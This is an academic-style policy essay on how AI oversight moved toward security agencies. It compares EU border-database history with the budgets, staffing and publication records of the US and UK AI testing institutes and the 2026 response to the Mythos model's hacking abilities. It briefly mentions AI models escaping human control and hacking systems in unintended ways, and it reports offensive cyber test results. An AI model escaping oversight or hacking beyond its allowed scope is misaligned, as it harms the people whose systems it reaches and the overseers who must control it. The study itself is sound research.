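The European Union's agency eu-LISA runs large databases on visa applicants, asylum seekers and people wanted by the police. In *The socio-genesis of a guild of 'digital technologies' justifying transnational interoperable databases*, Bigo (2020) traced the people behind the agency back to the 1980s, when European governments were planning to end checks at their shared borders and wanted a common database to compensate. These governments relied on police and border officers who understood databases and on specialists from companies such as Siemens and Honeywell Bull.

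Bigo also studied a rejected design. In 2007 a small Portuguese company offered countries joining the scheme a cheap copy of the existing database, which he considers largely sufficient for border checks. France, Germany, some European Commission officials and the companies building a more ambitious replacement fought the copy. The replacement arrived in 2013, after almost six years of delays, with search tools that police could use in investigations. Rejected designs are valuable evidence because they show that officials had a choice.

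For his chapter in *European Security, Borders, Crime and EU Law* (Gaudêncio, Bigo and colleagues, 2025), Bigo looked at directors' careers, the agency's board and its official plans, and interviewed insiders. One director served for about ten years and had close links to the police and some private security companies. A later director left to run a company that makes identity technology. A former member of the agency told Bigo, "we want an iron fist in a velvet glove" at the border.

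Bigo concluded that data specialists, whom the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol had regarded as "plumbers", had become a guild with a say over what counts as security. He does not think anyone planned the result, and in the 2020 article he calls the suspicion that the databases cast on travellers "a field effect wanted by nobody".

The agency had only 137 staff across three sites in 2019, according to Bigo's *Interoperability* (2021). Staff numbers understate its influence, much of which came from its contractors and its position between other agencies. But Bigo does not give the number of contractors, so the size of the guild is hard to check.

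### Testing a border agency's tasks one by one

Léonard (2011), in *FRONTEX and the Securitization of Migrants through Practices*, was more systematic. She counted an activity as securitizing if governments had traditionally used it against recognised security threats, such as terrorism or invasion, or if it was out of the ordinary for migration policy, even when legal.

Léonard then went through the six tasks in the law that created Frontex, using the agency's annual reports, its spending and an outside evaluation. The largest task was joint border operations, which cost about €40 million in 2009. By early 2010 Frontex could call on 26 helicopters, 113 vessels and 22 aeroplanes that member states had offered to lend each other. In 2009 it also ran four training courses for emergency border teams, which governments had deployed only once by early 2011. Léonard argued that these exercises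 kept alive the idea that migration could become an emergency at any time.

She concluded that all six of Frontex's tasks qualified. That may be correct, but a test that is too easy to pass would produce the same result. Even the training of border guards counted, although the courses had begun to cover fundamental rights. The rule suggested earlier for AI is stricter because it requires both a threat and a change in who may make decisions or have access to information.

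Her second criterion would be almost useless for AI because frontier models are so new that nearly anything a government does with them is out of the ordinary, even providing them to teachers. The first criterion works better. It would cover nuclear weapons scientists who test a model in a top secret setting, but not NIST staff who draft advice on benchmark statistics.

Léonard also distinguished what an agency does from how much power it has. She called Frontex "a rather weak actor", because member states controlled it and supplied most of its people and equipment. An AI testing centre could likewise do security work full time because a minister told it to, without having gained any influence of its own.

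### Where to look for AI

The most useful American record is probably the budget justification, in which an agency explains to Congress what it wants and why. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for 34 new AI posts to expand the testing centre, CAISI, and lists them by title and pay grade. Two are for senior specialists in cyber offense, 27 are for other scientists, engineers and technical staff, and five are for managers and administrators. The titles give little sign that security professionals would dominate the new staff, but they don't show where people worked before, and an "AI Evaluations Scientist" could have come from the NSA.

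The estimates that British ministries put to Parliament are usually too coarse to show what one institute does. The science ministry's annual accounts and its monthly lists of payments above £25,000 give more detail. Contract notices on the government's Find a Tender website can show, for instance, whether an institute has hired a defence company to write its tests. For American contracts, researchers need more than USAspending.gov, which leaves out "other transaction agreements".

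Job advertisements show which posts require a security clearance, and at what level. Career histories on official websites and LinkedIn show where people worked before, but former intelligence officers may describe an employer only as "government", so any count of them will probably be too low.

Organisation charts can omit offices and reporting lines. NIST's submission has a current chart and a proposed one, but neither includes CAISI, and a chart would not have shown CAISI's informal reporting to the White House. Memoranda of understanding name an office's partners and sometimes the subjects it works on, and minutes show who attends meetings and who has stopped attending. FOIA releases can supply both kinds of record. A refused request can also provide information, as the list of withheld records on the AI framework did.

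### An indicator for each step

Bourbeau's complaint about vague criteria applies to measurement too, so before collecting data, researchers should decide which indicators to use and which results would count against the theory. The table lists both for each of the six steps from routine work to security.

| Step | Indicator | Result that would count against securitization |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate moves | Which agency has the legal duty, the money and the final decision | The civilian office keeps all three |
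| People with security careers arrive | Share of senior staff with at least five years in defence, intelligence or policing | The share stays level or falls as the office grows |
| Staff re-sort risks into threat categories | Share of tests and staff time spent on harms without an attacker | The share holds steady or rises |
| Access rules change | Share of completed tests with a public report | The share holds steady or rises |
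| Tools and templates spread | Definitions from security agencies that turn up in other agencies' contracts and guidance | Other agencies write their own or copy civilian ones |
| The arrangement comes to seem normal | What happens after a change of government or a budget fight | Politicians reverse it easily |

For the third indicator, at least two people need to sort the same documents separately and compare results. For example, one reader might file the British institute's work on models that escape human control under threats, because the institute calls this a security risk, while another might file it under harms without an attacker. They would then reach opposite conclusions about the institute from the same publications.

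The fourth measure requires the total number of evaluations as well as the number published. CAISI has published only a small share of its evaluations, but researchers need to know the earlier share to tell whether this is a change. They also have to decide what counts as a public report. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is wrong if research includes guidance on methods.

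NIST's budget submission sets a target of eight published evaluations of frontier models in 2027 if Congress grants the extra money, and four if it does not. NIST apparently wrote this before June 2026, when officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication. If Congress grants the money but the evaluations are not published, that will be fairly good evidence that access has tightened.

### The two institutes, year by year

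A dash in this table marks a missing figure. American budgets are for fiscal years, which start in October of the year before.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: parent body | NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
| US: budget | — | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million, or $11 million by NIST's count |
| US: posts in all of NIST's AI work | — | — | 81 | 93 |
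| US: heads with security careers | — | 0 of 1 | — | 1 of 3, in part |
| US: partner agencies | — | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health, from November | The same, with intelligence agencies in its stated duties | More than ten agencies |
| US: published tests of named models | — | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 3, all of Chinese models |
| UK: parent body | Science ministry | Science ministry | Science ministry | Science ministry |
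| UK: budget | £100 million to start, not per year | — | — | — |
| UK: technical staff | — | More than 30 in May | — | — |
| UK: senior staff from security careers | — | — | — | — |
| UK: partner agencies | — | US institute | Home Office, with defence and cyber bodies named as partners | US centre and the Future of Work Unit |
| UK: blog posts so far | — | — | 25 by February | 97 by late October |

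The American budget figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a company blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, and need a better source. Elizabeth Kelly, the only head in 2024, had worked on economic policy at the White House. Chris Fall is counted as a partial case in 2026 because of his work in naval research.

The first two steps hardly appear in the table for the American centre. The clearest change is in its published tests, which covered an American model in late 2024 but, as far as is known, only Chinese models in 2026.

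The British rows show growth in publications, which is evidence against tighter access. The most important missing figure is the share of senior staff who came from security careers. In an institute of this size, one or two appointments from GCHQ or the Defence Ministry could change the result, so a researcher should fill in that row first. The science ministry's accounts and a few information requests could probably supply several of the other missing figures.

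The table also has no row for the NSA, which gained more power over AI models in June 2026 than either institute ever had. A flat budget at NIST could mean that little has changed or that the work is growing somewhere else.

### Traps in the numbers

The NSA's budget is secret. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the agency requested $10.8 billion for that year. A programme as large as CAISI would have been about a tenth of 1 per cent of that, too small to notice even if the government published the agency's total every year. Britain publishes one combined figure for its three main intelligence agencies, and a programme of that size would be too small to notice there too.

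Budgets, like contracts, can set ceilings. Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in 2026, according to the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ. The same text sets a floor for NIST's spending on AI as a whole, at "no less than" $55 million. Mistaking the larger figure for CAISI's budget would overstate that budget more than fivefold.

Even an exact appropriation can differ from what an agency spends. NIST received $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only about $38 million that year. Budget requests are an even less reliable guide to spending. NIST (2025) asked for about $707 million for its main research account in 2026, but Congress gave the agency's laboratories $844 million.

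Two official documents can also give different figures for the same budget without either being wrong. NIST's 2027 budget submission would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million. Gates and Szakal probably measured the increase from the amount Congress had approved for AI in 2026, while the submission started from that amount plus inflation. A researcher who took one year's figure from each document would find a $1 million change that never happened.

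Relabelling can create the appearance of growth or hide real growth. An agency that has protected computer networks for decades can call part of that work "AI security" and appear to have a new programme. Because American agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the number of contracts and job advertisements containing the old term will probably fall suddenly in October 2026, while the number containing the new term rises sharply.

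The available records are a biased sample because officials are more likely to release documents that reveal no secrets and embarrass nobody. A collection of FOIA releases may therefore make an office look duller and more harmless than it is. CAISI's published tests may likewise be a poor guide to what its staff work on.

Agencies can also publish less for reasons unrelated to security. New government-wide guidance, which NIST's submission describes as a way to save taxpayers' money, bars agencies from using federal funds to publish research unless a law requires it or an agency approves it in advance. If NIST's AI scientists publish less in 2027, a researcher would have to check whether its concrete and fire safety scientists are also publishing less.

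### Compared with what?

That check uses a comparison group, which is the best protection against finding a shift to security where there is none. A 30 per cent rise in spending on AI security means little until it is compared with spending on similar programmes that have no security purpose. NIST's accounts allow a simple version of this comparison, in millions of dollars.

| NIST programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
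|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Digital technology, including cybersecurity | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 |

In 2026 NIST's funding for AI rose by 10 per cent, but this is weak evidence of new urgency because funding for quantum science rose by 45 per cent and for biotechnology by 40 per cent. These increases came even though the total for NIST's laboratories was slightly lower than in the previous two years (NIST, 2026). AI did better in staffing, gaining 12 posts while quantum science and biotechnology lost 24 between them.

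The 2027 budget request reverses the funding pattern. AI is the only NIST programme that would grow, and all the growth would go to CAISI. The centre would get $16 million on top of its $11 million, while the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million. This is the budget's best evidence of a move towards security, because NIST wants most of the new money for rapid tests of what AI systems can do, including "national security threats". NIST also mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and Chinese models.

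Other parts of the request fit less well with a shift towards security. About $5 million of the increase would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST would also cut cybersecurity and privacy by about 5 per cent from the level needed to keep up with inflation. Quantum science and biotechnology would take much larger cuts, but a government moving money towards security in general would be unlikely to cut cybersecurity at all.

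The campaign for more money also had civilian support. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Bigo found a different alliance in Europe, where counter-terrorism officials and data specialists jointly pushed for the linked databases.

Quantum science and biotechnology are useful comparisons, but separating enthusiasm for security from enthusiasm for AI requires a comparison with civilian AI programmes. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, although federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This suggests that the Trump administration was favouring AI of many kinds, so CAISI might have asked for more money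 even if it had tested only civilian AI, such as medical chatbots.

A better test would follow several civilian programmes, such as AI for weather forecasting and AI for medical research, from 2023 onwards. The researcher would subtract their average growth from the growth of AI security programmes. If the two groups grew at the same rate, general enthusiasm for AI would be enough to explain the budgets. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown alike, which the researcher can partly check by comparing their growth before 2023. Percentages are also misleading for very small programmes, because a rise from $11 million to $27 million is 145 per cent but only $16 million.

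For now, the 2027 figures show only what the administration wanted. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate's version of the bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

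## Do routines explain the shift better than speeches, politics or real danger?

Budgets and staff numbers can show that AI work has moved towards security agencies, but not why. The possible causes are routine work, public speeches, party politics, agencies' self-interest and a real rise in danger. Each would produce a different order of events, so dates help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What should happen first | What would count against it |
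|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Agencies test, advise and sign agreements, and formal rules follow | The practice starts only after an order or a shock |
| Speeches | A leader publicly declares a threat, and agencies follow | Agencies act first, or leaders deny the threat |
| Party politics | A new government takes office and undoes its predecessor's policy, whatever AI can do | Opposing parties continue the same work |
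| Agency self-interest | Agencies lobby for the work, then gain money or powers | Agencies avoid the work |
| Real danger | AI becomes more capable, and governments soon respond | The response comes before the danger or does not match it |

Self-interest is only partly a rival to the Paris School's explanation, since Bigo also expects agencies to compete for money and missions. If self-interest is the cause, an official may deliberately exaggerate a threat to get a bigger budget. The Paris School's explanation is that the habits of a security career may lead an official to see threats everywhere. Outsiders rarely know which explanation fits a particular official.

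### Before 2026

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023, and American nuclear weapons scientists started testing Claude in April 2024. At about that time, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Security agencies were working on AI well before it could do much hacking, which fits the view that routines explain the shift.

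Someone who thinks real danger drove the shift can point out that the NSA's centre was mostly worried about the theft of AI models, which was already possible. Officials may also have seen the other dangers coming. But if a danger can explain a response that came before it, the timing of the response can never count against this explanation.

Routine work explains the American testing taskforce of November 2024 less well, because a presidential memorandum ordered it. But the taskforce is a good test of whether party politics explains the shift, because President Biden's government set it up and it grew under President Trump, who had revoked Biden's main order on AI.

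Party politics does explain the new names of the two institutes. The Labour government renamed Britain's about seven months after taking office, and the Trump administration renamed the American one after less than five. No sudden advance in AI came just before either change, and both ministers were answering complaints about free speech or censorship. Labour and the Republicans share little ideology, but each wanted to make its predecessor's project its own.

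### Who writes about threats?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for what drives the securitization of AI. They accept that securitization can happen through words or through practice, but they studied only words, in twenty-five American texts.

They distinguish two ways of writing about security. Threat language names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. A few texts used neither and treated AI as an ordinary policy matter with benefits and drawbacks to weigh.

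Most of the government texts about threats came from Trump's first term, while texts about risk were more common under Biden. The authors call this pattern inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on federal agencies' use of AI reads more like Biden's. The comparison also doesn't separate the president's influence from that of the kind of office that wrote each text. The 2019 report with 696 references to China came from a national security commission, which would probably have written about China under any president.

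The study gives more weight to the writer's institution. Defence and security bodies tend to write about threats, while civilian departments tend to write about risks to be managed. A Paris School scholar would expect this, and the finding is more persuasive because it comes from a study of speeches. But it shows only that offices write in ways that fit their roles, and cannot show that their routines changed policy.

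### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

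Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the experiment. Mythos gained this skill through general progress in coding and reasoning, not specific training, so other companies' models were likely to acquire it too.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive, and it kept most of the details secret because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which were tasks no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.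 It did so in three of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. In May, a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

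The institute had also shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

### Eight weeks to an executive order

Some officials were worried before the public had heard of Mythos. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about AI and cyberattacks (*Axios: Vance, Bessent held AI security talks before Mythos release*, 2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks at a private meeting in the Treasury (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons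 Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

The alarm also spread to Britain, where the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech on 15 April. The Bank's resilience group was arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of the country's eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

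On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, although the government was fighting his company in court over the supply-chain label. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive" and wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Trump privately signed the order for classified benchmarking.

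Real danger explains the timing of Trump's order better than routines, speeches or politics do. Trump had opposed new rules on AI and had gone more than 16 months without fully replacing Biden's order. He then ordered tests of the ability that had just improved sharply in Mythos. Politics helps explain why his order was mild, since he and his advisers had objected to a longer review.

Danger explains the form of the order less well. Britain faced the same model, Mythos, in the same month, and an institute in its science ministry tested it and published the scores. The United States classified its tests and gave the NSA the main decision. The comparison is imperfect because Britain does not regulate these American companies at home and GCHQ may have run secret tests of its own. But the NSA already had Mythos in April and American officials had been testing models in secret for two years, so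 the order extended existing arrangements.

If a speech turned AI into a security issue, Anthropic's own announcement is a better candidate than anything Trump said. Carlini and colleagues called Mythos a "watershed moment for security" and asked the industry to take urgent action. The Copenhagen School does not require the speaker to be a politician, so one could argue that a company declared the threat and the government was its audience. But Anthropic was asking companies to cooperate on defence, which is very different from asking for secret government tests, and Vance and Bessent had raised the subject before the announcement.

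The most frightening public claim came after the order. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later gave a milder account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours in a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

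If the exercise took place before 2 June, it may have influenced the order. It would then support two explanations, because the danger was real and the agency that reported it gained a new role.

### Calm words and secret tests

The order uses fairly calm language. It mentions threats and adversaries but introduces AI as raising "new national security considerations" that need "coordinated action", and much of its opening is about innovation (Federal Register). A researcher who coded only the wording might well classify it as risk or ordinary politics. Yet the order created a secret process, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells associate with threat language, so their method would probably have missed the order's most important feature.

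This matters for their advice, which is to manage AI as a risk and eventually as an ordinary policy matter. They argue that threat language helps governments bypass normal decision-making, takes money from other needs, and encourages rivalry between states, which makes agreements harder to reach. Managing a risk, by contrast, means planning for the long term and accepting that some danger will remain. They point out that governments already require companies to report test results for medicines and aircraft without treating either industry as a security problem.

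They admit that risk management also has a drawback, since it can make insecurity feel permanent, which is close to Bigo's "unease". They also admit that measures aimed at a rival can help everyone. If the United States made AI companies guard their model weights against China, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

The advice is sensible for most AI policy but harder to follow for hacking, where there are real adversaries and defenders need to know what those adversaries are doing. Much of the response to Mythos was risk management anyway. The British institute told organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. Trump's order combined mild words with secret tests, so the rules on secrecy would have to change as well as the way officials speak.

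### The measures against Anthropic

The year's two harshest measures had different causes from the June order. The supply-chain label in February is the strongest evidence for speeches as an explanation, because the public accusations came before the written justification. Anthropic had refused a contract term, but no new danger had appeared.

The export controls of 12 June are harder to explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued them in a letter, with no speech beforehand. They broke with the voluntary agreements officials had used until then, so routine does not explain them either. Danger is a possible cause, but the Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, danger does not explain why officials restricted only one company.

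Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) suggests more personal causes. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, which supports part of the earlier claim that Amazon and the NSA had both raised the alarm. Lutnick, who had reportedly been out of favour, suddenly became central. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official said. Self-interest and a quarrel with one company fit the episode at least as well as danger does, though this does not show that Lutnick acted to improve his standing.

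Bessent ran the Treasury and Lutnick the Commerce Department. Neither came from a security agency, yet they did as much as anyone in spring 2026 to make AI a security matter. This fits poorly with the Paris School's account and supports Bourbeau's criticism that Bigo pays too much attention to security professionals.

### The loud autumn

Three public events in the autumn looked like the dramatic politics that the Copenhagen School studies. They cannot have caused Trump's order for classified benchmarking, because all three came more than three months after it.

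On 14 September Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was answering Amodei and other technology leaders who wanted more government oversight. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The same day, Trump told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

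Trump was now telling the public to worry less about AI. This did not strictly contradict his June order, which was about hacking rather than extinction, and he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But the security work continued. Records that the White House later withheld show that officials were still writing to AI companies about trusted partners on 17 September. Similarly, detention in France grew after 1997 under a prime minister who spoke well of migration. This is strong evidence that the practice did not depend on alarming speeches.

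Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

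Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, so this routine comes from finance rather than intelligence. The accord also leaves decisions with company boards, so it does not meet the rule for turning AI into a security issue. Real danger probably explains the line about hacking, because three of the signatories had recently disclosed hacking incidents. Party politics may explain why Trump wanted an agreement at all, since AI had become a political liability and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

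On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members included the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Fortune), as well as Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its report was due in 120 days, in February 2027.

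A public announcement did give an intelligence chief more power over AI, but Trump justified it by saying that America should lead the world in a technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", not by naming a threat. Clayton's background does not support the Paris School either. He was a lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and he had his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job only in July. The most likely explanation is that Trump trusted him. The force was doing fairly ordinary administration by 19 October, when, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

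### Cases that are too close to call

Bessent's role in the June order could support almost any of the explanations. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was responding too slowly to Mythos, and the two disagreed over who was responsible for what. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The order then gave the Treasury the job of forming the clearinghouse for software flaws and a share of the benchmarking.

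Bessent may have been afraid for the banks, or wanted more power, or done what treasury secretaries habitually do when banks are at risk. Any of the three would have led him to ask for the same things. Earlier drafts of the order could help distinguish these explanations, because they might show who added the Treasury's and the NSA's roles, and whether this was before or after 7 April. The government has refused to release the one draft it identified, dated 24 May.

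Agencies' interest in using Mythos is just as ambiguous. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agency technology leaders complained in June that they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it on their networks. An agency might want Mythos because it fears attacks and needs the best tool for finding its own weaknesses, or just because it wants the newest tool.

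The reported order to the American testing centre to stop publishing has at least three plausible causes. Officials may have feared helping attackers, a rival office may have wanted control, or people used to classified work may have found secrecy natural. If an open-weight model later matches Mythos at hacking and officials still refuse to publish a report on Mythos, fear of helping attackers will no longer explain their refusal.
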